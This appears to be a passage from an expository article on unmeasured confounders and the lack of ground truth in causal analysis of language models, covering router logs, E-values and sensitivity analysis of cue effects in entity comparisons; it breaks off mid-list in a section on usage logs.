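# Unmeasured confounders and the missing ground truth in causal models of AI behaviour

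## What a hidden common cause does to a causal estimate, and why the error goes unseen

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates what a drug, a law or a piece of software changes, as distinct from what tends to accompany it. A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two can be correlated even if the first has no effect on the second. Warm weather, for example, increases both ice-cream sales and burglaries, but banning ice cream would not reduce burglaries. An analyst who has recorded the temperature can compare equally warm months, and the association disappears. If nobody recorded it, temperature is an unmeasured confounder, and the analyst cannot adjust for it directly.

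Causal estimates are also hard to check because ground truth, meaning a value of the effect known independently of the method under test, is almost always missing. An analyst who estimates that a law cut burglaries by a tenth never finds out how many burglaries there would have been without the law.

In a commentary on causal methods for AI, *Implications of causality in artificial intelligence*, Bélisle-Pipon (2025) notes that unmeasured confounders distort the estimates and that there is no ground truth to validate them against. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, face this problem in practice. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the developers' decisions are causal questions, such as which data to train on, which model should answer a query, and which of two systems is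 better. They say developers often answer these questions from historical logs that did not come from a randomised experiment.

### A router and its log

A router is a program that reads each prompt and picks which of several language models will answer it. Suppose a company has two models, A and B. Half of its prompts are easy and half are hard, and A is better at both kinds. The company considers A stronger, so its router sends A most of the hard prompts. The log records which model answered and whether the answer succeeded, but not how hard the prompt was.

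| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Success rate of B | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share the router sends to A | 20% | 80% |
| Share the router sends to B | 80% | 20% |

Each model receives half of the traffic. A's prompts are 20% easy and 80% hard, so its success rate in the log is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. B's prompts are 80% easy and 20% hard, so its rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. An engineer who compares the two rates will conclude that B is better by six points, although A beats B on both easy and hard prompts. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Frauen and colleagues warn of almost the same case, in which a larger model that receives the harder queries can look worse than a smaller one.

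### The quantity the engineer wants

The engineer wants to know how often A would succeed if the company sent it every prompt, and how often B would. Statisticians write this with two potential outcomes for each prompt. Y(A) is 1 if A would succeed on that prompt and 0 if it would fail, and Y(B) is defined the same way for B. The effect of choosing A over B on one prompt is Y(A) − Y(B).

Nobody can observe both terms of that difference on the same case. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Once the router has sent a prompt to B, the log contains Y(B) but not the counterfactual Y(A), the outcome if the router had sent the same prompt to A.

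Holland described two ways round the problem, one of which relies on stability. If a light switch behaves the same from one minute to the next, a person can try it both ways and treat the two trials as if they were one. Holland pointed out that nobody can completely verify this assumption, though it is often very plausible for physical devices. It is plausible for language models too, since an engineer can reload the same model and give it the same prompt again. But she cannot return a customer to the state they were in before the conversation, so where success means that the customer's problem went away, each conversation gives only one outcome.

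The other way is to set aside the single case and take an average over the whole population. For the router, the average effect is E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)], where E is the mean over all prompts. A quantity defined this exactly, before anyone considers how to compute it, is called an estimand. With half the prompts easy and half hard, E[Y(A)] = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 and E[Y(B)] = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. The true effect of choosing A is therefore +0.15, while the difference in the log is −0.06.

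The gap between the two numbers can be accounted for exactly. The prompts that went to A included one easy prompt for every four hard ones, and on those prompts A beats B by 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.18 on average. But B would have succeeded on only 0.48 of them, against 0.72 of the prompts it did receive, so the mix of prompts gives B an advantage of 0.24. The logged difference is therefore 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06, and the log alone doesn't show how to split it into these two parts. Holland called the logged difference the prima facie causal effect. He showed that, when the effect is the same on every unit, it equals the true effect plus the difference there would have been between the groups without the treatment. When the effect varies, as it does here, the first term becomes the average effect over the cases that received the treatment.

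### Seeing and setting

A causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, shows where the unwanted term comes from. The router's graph has three arrows: difficulty → model, difficulty → success, and model → success. The engineer cares only about the last one, but model and success are also connected through difficulty. This connection is a back-door path, meaning that it leaves "model" backwards along an arrow pointing into it. It produces an association between model and success whether or not the choice of model matters.

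A structural causal model adds equations to the picture. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of background variables whose values come from outside the model, a set of variables inside the model, a function for each inside variable that computes it from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. If D is difficulty, M is the model that answers and Y is success, then the router's rule is a function that computes M from D and some randomness, and another function computes Y from M, D and luck.

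An intervention replaces one of these functions. To send every prompt to A, the engineer replaces the router's rule with the constant M = A and leaves the other functions alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(M = A). The model no longer depends on anything, so the arrow from difficulty to model disappears, and so does the back-door path. So P(Y = 1 | M = A), the success rate among prompts the router sent to A, is 0.66, while P(Y = 1 | do(M = A)), the success rate if every prompt went to A, is 0.75.

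Bareinboim and colleagues work through a medical example with a much larger reversal. A quarter of a population is naturally resistant to a disease, and only resistant people get hypertension. Doctors give a drug mostly to patients with hypertension. The drug helps resistant people and harms everyone else. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients, so the drug appears very effective. But 25% of the population would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if no one did. The drug looks safe for everyone because the doctors choose well, giving it mostly to people it helps.

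Randomisation removes the same arrow in practice. If the company routes prompts by tossing a fair coin, each model receives half easy prompts and half hard ones, apart from chance imbalances that shrink as the number of prompts grows. The plain averages are then 0.75 and 0.60, and their difference is the effect. Holland calls this condition independence, meaning that the assignment carries no information about the potential outcomes. Randomisation is especially valuable because it balances even the factors nobody thought of.

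Even perfectly randomised routing gives only average success rates, which don't show what would have happened in an individual case. If model A succeeds at a rate of 0.75 and model B at 0.60, then out of every hundred prompts, A might succeed on 15 that B would fail and fail none that B would get right. With the same rates, A might instead succeed on 40 that B would fail and fail 25 that B would get right. Whether the other model would have saved a particular failed conversation is a counterfactual question that no amount of randomised routing can settle.

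### A different world with the same log

Suppose the engineer suspects confounding and goes back to the log for evidence. She will find none, and the example of a second company shows why.

At this company the router chooses between the models by tossing a fair coin, so difficulty doesn't affect the choice. A has a 0.66 chance of success on any prompt, and B has a 0.72 chance. B is better by 0.06, and the logged comparison is correct. The table compares this case with the original one, in which the router sorts prompts by difficulty. The first four rows show everything that a log of models and outcomes can contain.

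| | Sorting world | Coin-flip world |
|---|---|---|
| Share of log: A, success | 0.09 easy + 0.24 hard = 0.33 | 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33 |
| Share of log: A, failure | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Share of log: B, success | 0.32 easy + 0.04 hard = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 |
| Share of log: B, failure | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| True effect of choosing A over B | +0.15 | −0.06 |

The logs from the two worlds are identical, but the right decisions are opposite. Any statistic the engineer computes from the log would be the same in both worlds, so she cannot tell from the log which world she is in.

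The effect of choosing A is not identified without an assumption about how the model was chosen. An estimand is identified when the data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value. Assuming that a coin chose the model leaves one value, −0.06. Without that assumption, the log is consistent with a wide range of effects. A succeeded on 0.33 of all prompts and was never run on half of them, so E[Y(A)] could be anything from 0.33 to 0.83. By the same reasoning, E[Y(B)] lies between 0.36 and 0.86. The effect of choosing A could therefore be anywhere from −0.53 to +0.47. This range is half as wide as it would be with no log at all, but it still includes both positive and negative effects.

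Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the problem in this example is general. For any structural causal model, there is another that generates exactly the same observational data but gives a different answer to some question about interventions. They illustrate this with two coins. In one model, the first coin decides whether a patient receives a treatment and the second decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the other model, the patient receives the treatment only when the coins match, and recovers if the first coin shows heads. The patient also recovers if the first coin shows tails, the second shows heads, and the patient has had the treatment. This last rule never takes effect in ordinary records, because patients whose coins differ don't receive the treatment. Both models produce each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery a quarter of the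 time. If everyone is given the treatment regardless of the coins, half recover under the first model and three quarters under the second.

Their fuller result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, also covers counterfactuals. For almost all structural causal models, observational data underdetermine the effects of interventions, and experimental data underdetermine counterfactuals. ("Almost all" has a technical meaning: a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution is an exception with probability zero.) Recent work, including *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), starts from this theorem. The theorem does not make causal inference hopeless, as the paper presenting it makes clear. It applies when someone has data but no assumptions about the mechanism. A partial graph, or knowledge of how the router works, sometimes makes it possible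 to infer what the data alone leave undetermined, but the answer then depends on those assumptions.

More data does not remove the bias. With 10,000 logged prompts, the engineer's 95% confidence interval for A's effect runs from about −0.078 to −0.042. With a million, it runs from −0.062 to −0.058. The true effect in the sorting world is +0.15, so the larger log only makes her more confident in the wrong sign. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains that ordinary statistical assumptions, such as a Bayesian's initial guess about a parameter, matter less as observations accumulate, whereas an estimate stays sensitive to its causal assumptions at any sample size. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, for one family of systems, a description of fixed length can cover all the observational answers, but the interventional answers take a number of bits that grows with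 the square of the system's size, and infinite observational data would not close the gap.

Testing on held-out data, the standard check in machine learning, also fails to reveal the error. Suppose the engineer trains a model on part of the data to predict success from the choice of A or B, then scores it on the rest. The best it can do is output 0.66 for A and 0.72 for B. Its score, the average squared distance between prediction and outcome, is 0.213 in both worlds, where lower is better. Now suppose a colleague in the sorting world knows the true averages and enters 0.75 and 0.60 instead. She scores 0.224. The wrong causal answer scores better than the right one because the test prompts went through the same router as the training prompts. The engineer's numbers are correct for forecasting next week's log under that router, and mislead only when somebody uses them to decide what the router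 should do.

### What adjustment needs

If the company does record difficulty, the engineer can repair the estimate. She compares the models within each level of difficulty and then averages the results in the proportions of the whole population:

P(Y = 1 | do(M = A)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | M = A, D = d) × P(D = d), summed over the levels d.

A's advantage over B is 0.1 on easy prompts and 0.2 on hard prompts. Each kind makes up half of the traffic, so the weighted average is 0.15, which is the true effect. This method, called adjustment, requires each model to have received some prompts of each kind. If the router had sent every hard prompt to A, there would be no record of B on hard prompts to compare with.

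It also requires that, among prompts with the same recorded difficulty, the choice of model is unrelated to how either model would have done. This is the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, and it cannot be confirmed from the log. The router might also respond to conversation length, which nobody recorded, and both models might do badly in long conversations. The table of two worlds would then apply again within each level of difficulty, with one pair of worlds for easy prompts and another for hard ones. Pearl states the general principle that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational studies do not test.

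The analyst need not measure the hidden cause. In the drug example, resistance is the hidden common cause, but it affects the doctors' decisions only through hypertension, which is on the chart, so adjusting for hypertension alone recovers the survival rates of 25% and 40% exactly. The same approach may work for routers. If a router decides only from inputs the company stores, plus some independent randomness, difficulty can affect its choice only through those inputs, so adjusting for them would block the back-door path. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) trains a router on logged data of this kind, correcting for the way the old system assigned queries, and reports better results than strong baselines on public routing benchmarks. This correction still requires the log to contain whatever drove the old choices. People sometimes pick the model themselves, for reasons that no log contains, and Frauen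 and colleagues say it is an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and the logged context is enough.

Adjusting for every available variable can make the estimate worse, because not every variable associated with both model and success is a confounder.

A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome. Suppose, leaving difficulty aside, that A is better because it writes out its working on 80% of prompts, against 30% for B. Replies with working succeed at a rate of 0.81 and replies without it at 0.51, whichever model wrote them, so the overall rates are 0.75 and 0.60, as before. An engineer who compares the models separately on replies with working and replies without it finds no difference in either group, because she has adjusted for the thing that made A better. Her estimate of zero correctly measures A's advantage apart from its habit of showing its working, but it leaves out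 the advantage that comes from that habit.

A collider is a common effect of two variables. Suppose a coin flip assigns each prompt to A or B, so there is no confounding, and conversations are long when the prompt is hard or when B answers, because B asks many questions back. The engineer studies only the long conversations. Those with A all have hard prompts, and their success rate is 0.60. Those with B have a fair mixture of easy and hard prompts, and their success rate is also 0.60. A's real advantage of 0.15 disappears because selecting on length has made A's prompts harder than B's, which is the imbalance that the coin flip had removed.

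No statistical test sorts variables into these kinds. Pearl notes that a traditional definition of a confounder, as something associated with both treatment and outcome, also fits any mediator. The two differ in the direction of the causal arrows, and the analyst has to supply that knowledge. Arguments about a causal claim should usually focus on how she got it and whether it is correct.

### What can stand in for the truth

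Test sets work for prediction because every test case includes the correct answer. In a causal problem, the correct answer for a case is the difference between two potential outcomes, and the data contain at most one of them. Grünbaum, Stern and Lang (2023), in *Quantitative probing*, trace the failure of test sets for causal models to the assumption that past and future cases come from the same distribution. Causal models are meant to predict the effects of interventions, which change that distribution.

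They also review how researchers have tried to check causal models anyway, and find drawbacks in each method. Bounds on the possible error do not show how close the model is to the correct one. Simulated data have a known answer, but anyone who knew enough to simulate the system realistically would hardly need the causal analysis. Generic tests, such as replacing the treatment with random numbers to see whether the estimated effect drops to zero, catch gross mistakes but may miss a plausible wrong model. The engineer's comparison in the sorting world would pass this test. If she randomly shuffles the column of model names, the gap between A and B goes to zero, as it should, and when she restores the real column it is −0.06 again. They propose having the model estimate several other effects whose sizes an expert already knows. Getting one wrong lowers confidence in the estimate that matters,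 while getting several right raises confidence but does not prove that estimate correct.

AI researchers have some options that a doctor or an economist lacks, since they can rerun their subject and even build it to order. The cases that follow rely on five substitutes for the missing truth:

- In a randomised trial, chance assigns the treatment, so that a difference of averages estimates the effect, sometimes in combination with a larger log.
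- With edited inputs, a researcher changes one feature of a text, holds the rest fixed and runs the same model on both versions.
- Built-in answers come from data or networks that somebody constructed around a known effect or mechanism, which is especially useful where several explanations fit the same network.
- Bounds give the range of effects that the data allow, or the strength a hidden confounder would need to overturn a result, as the E-value does.
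- Null tests apply a method where the right answer is zero, and a clearly non-zero result counts against the method.

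## Which cues drive a language model's choice between two entities

A language model asked whether the Danube or the Nile is longer might compare two lengths it learned in training, but it might also favour the river that more people read about or the one the question mentions first. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tried to measure how much each of these cues affects the answer. Every question in their study has a known correct answer, so mistakes are easy to count, but no database lists the true effect of each cue on the model's choice.

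The researchers took ten numerical attributes, such as river length, stadium capacity and atomic number, from the public database Wikidata, with up to 1,000 entities for each. They paired every entity with one partner from the lower half of the values and one from the upper half. They put each pair into six question templates, three asking for the larger entity and three for the smaller, and ran each template with the entities in both orders, giving twelve prompts per pair. They tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest current systems. Separately, they asked each model for the numerical values, such as the length of the Danube in kilometres.

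The models often made choices that contradicted the numbers they gave for the two entities. Ranking the pair by those numbers was right considerably more often than the model's direct answer. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much bigger models but did worse on the direct comparison, so ignorance of the facts cannot explain their mistakes.

Lehmann and colleagues looked at three surface cues: order, popularity and co-occurrence. Order is whether the question names the larger entity first. They took popularity from QRank, a ranking based on page views. Co-occurrence is whether a name tends to appear near words like "longest" or near words like "shortest". They estimated it from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together.

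Popularity and co-occurrence are both correlated with the correct answer. The more popular country is also the more populous one in 68% of pairs, and the country favoured by co-occurrence is the more populous one equally often. Among chemical elements, the more popular one has the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are more familiar. A model that always answered correctly would therefore appear to favour the more popular country and the less popular element.

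### Balancing the measured cues

To separate the cues, Lehmann and colleagues labelled each prompt with four yes-or-no features: whether the larger entity comes first, whether it is the more popular one, whether co-occurrence favours it, and whether the model's own numbers rank the pair correctly. These features make 16 combinations. Within each template, they counted the prompts in the rarest combination and drew that many from each of the other fifteen. They call the result the Balanced-Orthogonal Subset (BOS).

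In BOS, popularity agrees with the truth in half of the prompts, and in half of those where co-occurrence is misleading. Prompts with and without the popularity cue therefore no longer differ systematically in co-occurrence. BOS achieves this by discarding data, whereas the adjustment for difficulty in the router's log served the same purpose by reweighting it.

BOS discards many prompts. For Qwen3-1.7B, it keeps 7,728 of 18,302 river prompts and 192 of 4,703 country prompts. For Qwen3-32B, it keeps 90 of 4,704 country prompts. Ninety prompts cannot be split into 16 equal groups, so some combinations of cues were probably missing, and the cues in that set cannot be fully independent. Several other small sets, mostly of countries, peppers and elements, have the same problem. Lehmann and colleagues consider the remaining data sufficient.

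BOS also changes the estimand. It estimates the effect of popularity in a collection where popularity does not predict size, although popularity does predict size in ordinary questions about countries.

The risk ratio reported for each feature is the accuracy when the feature favours the correct answer divided by the accuracy when it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no association. For the order in which the entities are named, the reported value is the ratio or its inverse, whichever is above 1. The direction of this association means little, because a preference for the first-named entity helps when that entity is larger and the question asks for the larger, but hurts when the question asks for the smaller.

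Order was the strongest surface cue in every model, with a risk ratio of almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. Popularity had ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25 and co-occurrence about 1.05 to 1.15, in both small and large models. In most of the smaller models, order mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right, while in the largest models the ratio for the numbers reached about 1.5. When the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning first, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and in the two larger ones the surface cues had almost no effect.

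Lehmann and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict each language model's choices from the surface cues alone. Its average accuracy was between 59% and 70%, depending on the language model, and for the smallest language models it predicted choices better than the model's own numbers did. Like the held-out score of the router's engineer, this accuracy measures prediction and cannot establish what caused the choices.

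### A cue outside the sixteen combinations

BOS protects only against confounding by the cues included in it, as Lehmann and colleagues stress, so an unmeasured cue could still produce the popularity result.

The size of the gap between the two entities is a good candidate for an unmeasured confounder. A very long river is likely to be more famous than a very short one, but if two rivers are similar in length, either may be the more famous. So the prompts in which popularity gives the right answer probably have wider gaps on average. Wide gaps also make the question easier, since a rough idea of the two lengths is enough to answer it. Balancing on whether the model's numbers rank the pair correctly only partly controls for this, because the numbers in a correct ranking can be far apart or close together.

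Lehmann and colleagues had already measured the gap between the model's two numbers. They used it in a separate analysis that compared the prompts on which a model followed its own numbers with those on which it followed the surface cues. In models with 32 billion parameters, the gap was about 0.79 standard deviations wider on the prompts where the model followed its numbers. In the 1-billion models, the difference was only 0.04. They could therefore have balanced on the gap as well, though they would have lost still more data. Other possible confounders would need new measurements, such as the length of a name, the language it comes from, or how often it appears in the training text. Page views are only a rough substitute for that frequency.

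Invented numbers show how the gap could create an apparent popularity effect when there is none. Suppose a model's choices don't depend on popularity, and it gets 72% of wide-gap prompts and 48% of narrow-gap prompts right. If 60% of the prompts where popularity favours the correct answer have wide gaps, compared with 40% of the others, the model's accuracy is 0.624 in the first group and 0.576 in the second. The risk ratio is therefore 1.08.

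### From Cornfield's inequality to the E-value

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to account for a result. It grew out of the argument over smoking. In the 1950s, critics suggested that an unmeasured characteristic, "X", made people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher thought it might be genetic. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, describes this as the most difficult challenge for Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues in their 1959 review of the evidence. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. Cornfield and his colleagues showed that X could explain all of that only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could suggest a candidate.

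Cornfield's inequality sets a separate minimum strength for each of the confounder's two links. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) combines the two links into a single, stricter condition. The gap example is enough to derive this condition.

Assume again that popularity has no effect. Let wide-gap prompts succeed g times as often as narrow-gap ones. Let p₁ be the share of wide-gap prompts among those where popularity is right, and p₀ the share among the others. The observed risk ratio is then

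RR = (1 + (g − 1)p₁) / (1 + (g − 1)p₀).

Write r for p₁/p₀, so that p₀ = p₁/r. With r and g both above 1, the fraction grows as p₁ grows, and p₁ cannot exceed 1. Putting p₁ = 1 gives the largest risk ratio that the hidden cue can produce:

F = rg / (r + g − 1).

Ding and VanderWeele call F the bounding factor. They prove that the bound holds for confounders with any number of levels, and for several confounders together. The success rate at each level lies between the lowest and highest rates, so they write it as a mixture of those two. This turns any confounder into one with two levels, whose r is no larger than the largest ratio for any original level. They also prove that, if the cue has an effect, the true risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by F.

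If g grows without limit, F approaches r, so r must be at least RR. This is Cornfield's inequality, and the same step with r and g exchanged gives the minimum for g. The E-value is the answer when both links have the same strength. With r = g = E, the bounding factor is E²/(2E − 1). Setting this equal to RR gives E² − 2·RR·E + RR = 0. One root is below 1 and so of no use, and the other is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

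Ding and VanderWeele use a smoking study with a risk ratio of 10.73. A confounder linked to both smoking and the outcome by risk ratios of 10.73 would satisfy Cornfield's inequality, but its bounding factor is only 5.63, so smoking would still multiply the risk by at least 10.73/5.63 = 1.91. If the two links were equal, each would have to be at least 20.95 to explain away the whole association.

A confounder needs at least these strengths, but reaching them may not be enough. In the gap example, r and g are both 1.5, so F = 1.125, but the gap produced a ratio of only 1.08. To reach 1.125, all the prompts where popularity is right and two thirds of the others would need wide gaps. Accuracy would then be 0.72 on the first group and 0.64 on the second.

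### What the reported E-values amount to

Lehmann and colleagues report an E-value of 3.28 for order in Qwen3-1.7B. Inverting the E-value formula gives a risk ratio of E²/(2E − 1) = 10.76/5.56, or about 1.93, which fits the reported ratio of almost 2. They explain the measure with an E-value of 1.5, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 2.25/2 = 1.125, or a gain of eight points on a base accuracy of 64%.

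| Cue | Reported risk ratio | E-value from that ratio | Reported E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, Qwen3-1.7B | almost 2 | just under 3.41 | 3.28 |
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 | 1.43 to 1.81 | about 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Co-occurrence | about 1.05 to 1.15 | 1.28 to 1.57 | about 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Model's own numbers, largest models | around 1.5 | 2.37 | above 2 |

The E-values of 1.1 to 1.6 for popularity and co-occurrence correspond to risk ratios of 1.01 to 1.16, which is lower than the range reported for popularity. All of these ranges are approximate, and whichever figures are used, a moderately strong hidden cue would be enough to explain both effects away. Lehmann and colleagues say that unmeasured variables could more easily explain these two effects than the effect of order.

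An E-value also depends on the base rate, because it is calculated from the risk ratio alone. A gain of ten points is a risk ratio of 1.2 for a model that starts at 50% and 1.125 for one that starts at 80%. Lehmann and colleagues therefore warn against comparing risk ratios between models, and the same limitation applies to E-values.

The E-value even depends on whether the analyst counts right answers or wrong ones. A rise from 80% to 90% correct gives a risk ratio of 1.125 and an E-value of 1.5. The same rise halves the errors from 20% to 10%, giving a risk ratio of 2 and an E-value of 3.41. Both calculations are valid, because g refers to success in one and to failure in the other, but a reader could easily think the first result is fragile and the second robust. Logistic regression adds another step because it produces odds ratios. When the outcome is common, as correct answers are, *Methodological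 Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio before using the formula.

Differences in percentage points stay the same size however the outcome is counted. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) extends Cornfield's condition to them. For a confounder with two levels to explain the whole observed difference, the difference in how common it is between the groups, multiplied by the difference it makes to the outcome, must be at least that large. To explain ten points, each must be at least about 32 points if the two are equal. The condition gets weaker as the number of levels increases, and a gap in length has a great many levels.

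### Trying the formula where the answer is known

We can test the bound on the router's log. B's logged success rate of 72% against A's 66% gives a risk ratio of 1.09 and an E-value of 1.41. Easy prompts were four times as common in B's traffic as in A's, so r = 4. They succeeded at most twice as often as hard ones under the same model, so g = 2. Both r and g are well above 1.41, and F = 8/5 = 1.6. The true ratio must therefore be at least 1.09/1.6 = 0.68. It is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80, which satisfies the bound. Because the bound is below 1, it is consistent with the correct conclusion that A is better.

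The coin-flip company has the same log and so the same E-value, although nothing confounded its comparison. An E-value is calculated only from the observed association, so it can't show whether a confounder exists. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that an E-value doesn't correct the estimate either. An engineer has to know something about the router to decide whether a link of 1.41 is likely.

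### Objections to the E-value

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum made a similar complaint in 2019. They argued that the E-value simply rises with the effect estimate and so adds no information to it, that there can be no general rule for how small is too small, and that an automatic calculation may give researchers an excuse not to think about confounding. They later surveyed 87 articles that used the E-value. Only 34 named a specific confounder missing from the analysis, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for its confidence interval.

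VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that researchers misuse the E-value and suspect that many report it only when it is large. But they also note that in the survey's comparison group of 69 papers from the same journals, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. That is a fair argument for reporting something, but it doesn't answer the first objection, because the E-value is still only the risk ratio in another form. That form does, however, let an expert compare it with known causes.

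They say they never proposed cut-offs because whether a value is large or small depends on the subject and on what the analyst has already adjusted for. But without cut-offs, readers have little to go by. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) gave four chatbots the results of four medical studies and asked how likely it was that unmeasured confounding explained them. At an E-value of 4.25, three of the four answered "unlikely". At 1.32, in a study of back pain, one answered "highly likely" and the others "possibly". The back-pain researchers had called their results, with E-values from 1.32 to 1.92, moderately robust. Most of the range for popularity and co-occurrence falls in this disputed region.

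VanderWeele and Mathur recommend also calculating an E-value for the confidence limit closest to 1. Lehmann and colleagues calculate their E-values from the point estimates. If popularity had a ratio of 1.15 with a lower limit of 1.05, the E-value would be 1.57 for the estimate and 1.28 for the limit. If the interval included 1, the E-value for the limit would be 1.

VanderWeele and Mathur also warn that even a large E-value provides little evidence for causation if several unmeasured confounders act together, and that with three or four important ones the data are probably unsuitable for the question. This warning is more serious for language models than their other one. A river's name has a length, a language of origin, a region and a history in the training text, all of which may correlate with its popularity, so there seem to be many confounders rather than one.

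### Benchmarks and negative controls

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, proposed comparing the hidden confounder with a measured one. Their method applies to linear regression and describes each link by the share of variation it explains. Let R²_D be the share of the remaining variation in the cue that the hidden confounder explains, once the measured variables have explained what they can, and let R²_Y be the same for the outcome with the cue also taken into account. The size of the bias is

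standard error × √(df × R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)),

where df is the number of degrees of freedom, roughly the number of prompts.

In an invented regression on 6,400 prompts, popularity raises accuracy by 8 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. If co-occurrence explains 1% of the variation in popularity and 0.5% of the variation in correctness, a hidden cue of about the same strength would bias the estimate by 0.7 points. A hidden cue three times as strong in both respects would bias it by about 2.1 points, leaving most of the effect. To bring the estimate to zero, a confounder would have to explain 8% of the variation in both popularity and correctness, a figure Cinelli and Hazlett call the robustness value. The benchmark depends on a judgement that no hidden cue is much stronger than the best measured one, but people who know the subject can debate that more easily than a value of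 1.5 on its own.

An analyst would have to take the benchmark from the full data, because the resampling in BOS removes the measured confounding and, with it, the evidence of how large confounding tends to be. Popularity and co-occurrence are independent in BOS, so co-occurrence explains none of the popularity cue there. A hidden cue three times as strong would also explain none of it, and the formula would give a bias of zero for any multiple.

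A negative control is a test for an effect where none can exist. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) recommended the practice for epidemiology in *Negative Controls*. The analyst keeps the suspected confounder in place but removes every way the cause could act, so any association that remains must come from something other than that cause.

To test the popularity cue, a researcher could take the same river pairs, replace the names with "River A" and "River B", and state both lengths in the question. Fame then cannot affect the model's answer, but the gap between the lengths can. If accuracy is still higher on the pairs where the more popular river is the longer one, the gap is a confounder, and the difference in accuracy roughly indicates how much it matters. The test is useless if the model answers every question correctly, and a null result would not rule out hidden cues that work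 through the names.

Page views recorded after a model finished training could serve as a control, because they cannot have influenced the model. If they still correlate with the model's accuracy among pairs of entities that were equally popular before training ended, the correlation probably reflects some lasting property of the entities, or the earlier page views were a poor measure of popularity.

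### Cues that a researcher can set

None of this was necessary for order, because Lehmann and colleagues set that cue themselves by putting every pair to every model in both orders. The two versions of a prompt contain the same rivers, so they have the same gap, popularity and unmeasured properties. Asking both ways balances these exactly, whereas randomising the order of each pair would have balanced them only on average. Drawing the BOS sample breaks up some of the matched prompts, but that leaves only chance differences. Order therefore needs an E-value less than any other cue does, although its E-value of 3.28 is the largest among the surface cues.

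Changing the order of the names can also show whether order decided a model's answer to a single prompt. The models ran with greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next word, so a repeated prompt should give the same answer, much like Holland's light switch. In a further run, the researchers swapped the two names in prompts where a model's choice had agreed with both its own numbers and the surface-cue regression. The larger models kept their answer about eight times in ten, including roughly three in ten where the regression now predicted the other entity. Small and mid-sized models often changed their answer when the order changed, which shows that order had decided the answer for those prompts.

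The researchers also controlled the wording of the question, and they ran every pair through all six templates. They could not set popularity or co-occurrence, because nobody can assign fame to a real river. Swapping in a more famous river of the same length also changes the name and the history attached to it, while an invented river has no fame and no length that the model has learned. To change only a river's fame, a researcher would have to change the model's training text.

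## Comparing models from usage logs

A company can choose which language model answers a customer, but overriding people's own choices disrupts the service. Most data on how well models serve their users therefore comes from people who picked the model themselves. The unmeasured confounder is then often something about the person, such as taste or skill, that no log contains.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study this problem in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. One of their examples is a reader who prefers concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates its summaries highly. Invented numbers show how far such choices can mislead a comparison of models. Suppose half the readers of a news service like short summaries and half like long ones. Model A writes a short summary for 80% of articles and a long one for the rest, and model B does the reverse. Nine in ten readers who like short summaries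 choose A, and nine in ten of those who like long ones choose B. The table gives the share of summaries that each group approves.

| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who like short summaries | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Readers who like long summaries | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average over all readers | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If everyone used A, the approval rate would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62. If everyone used B, it would be 0.68, so B is better by six points. In the log, though, 90% of A's users like short summaries. Those users approve 84% of what A writes, while the others approve 40%, so A's logged rate is 0.796. B's is 0.696, so A looks better by ten points.

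### The graph, the data and the assumptions

Jin and Syrgkanis use five variables. X is the context, meaning the prompt and anything else the model receives. U is the user's hidden state, A is the model, M is the text it writes, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. U has arrows to both A and Y, which opens a back-door path between the model and the score. The graph has no arrow from U to M, because a model responds only to its input, and none directly from A to Y, because the model affects the score only through its text.

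They want to know μ(a), the average score if the whole population used model a, and q(x, a), the average score of model a in context x. They assume three sources of data:

- The log is large, and its users chose their own models.
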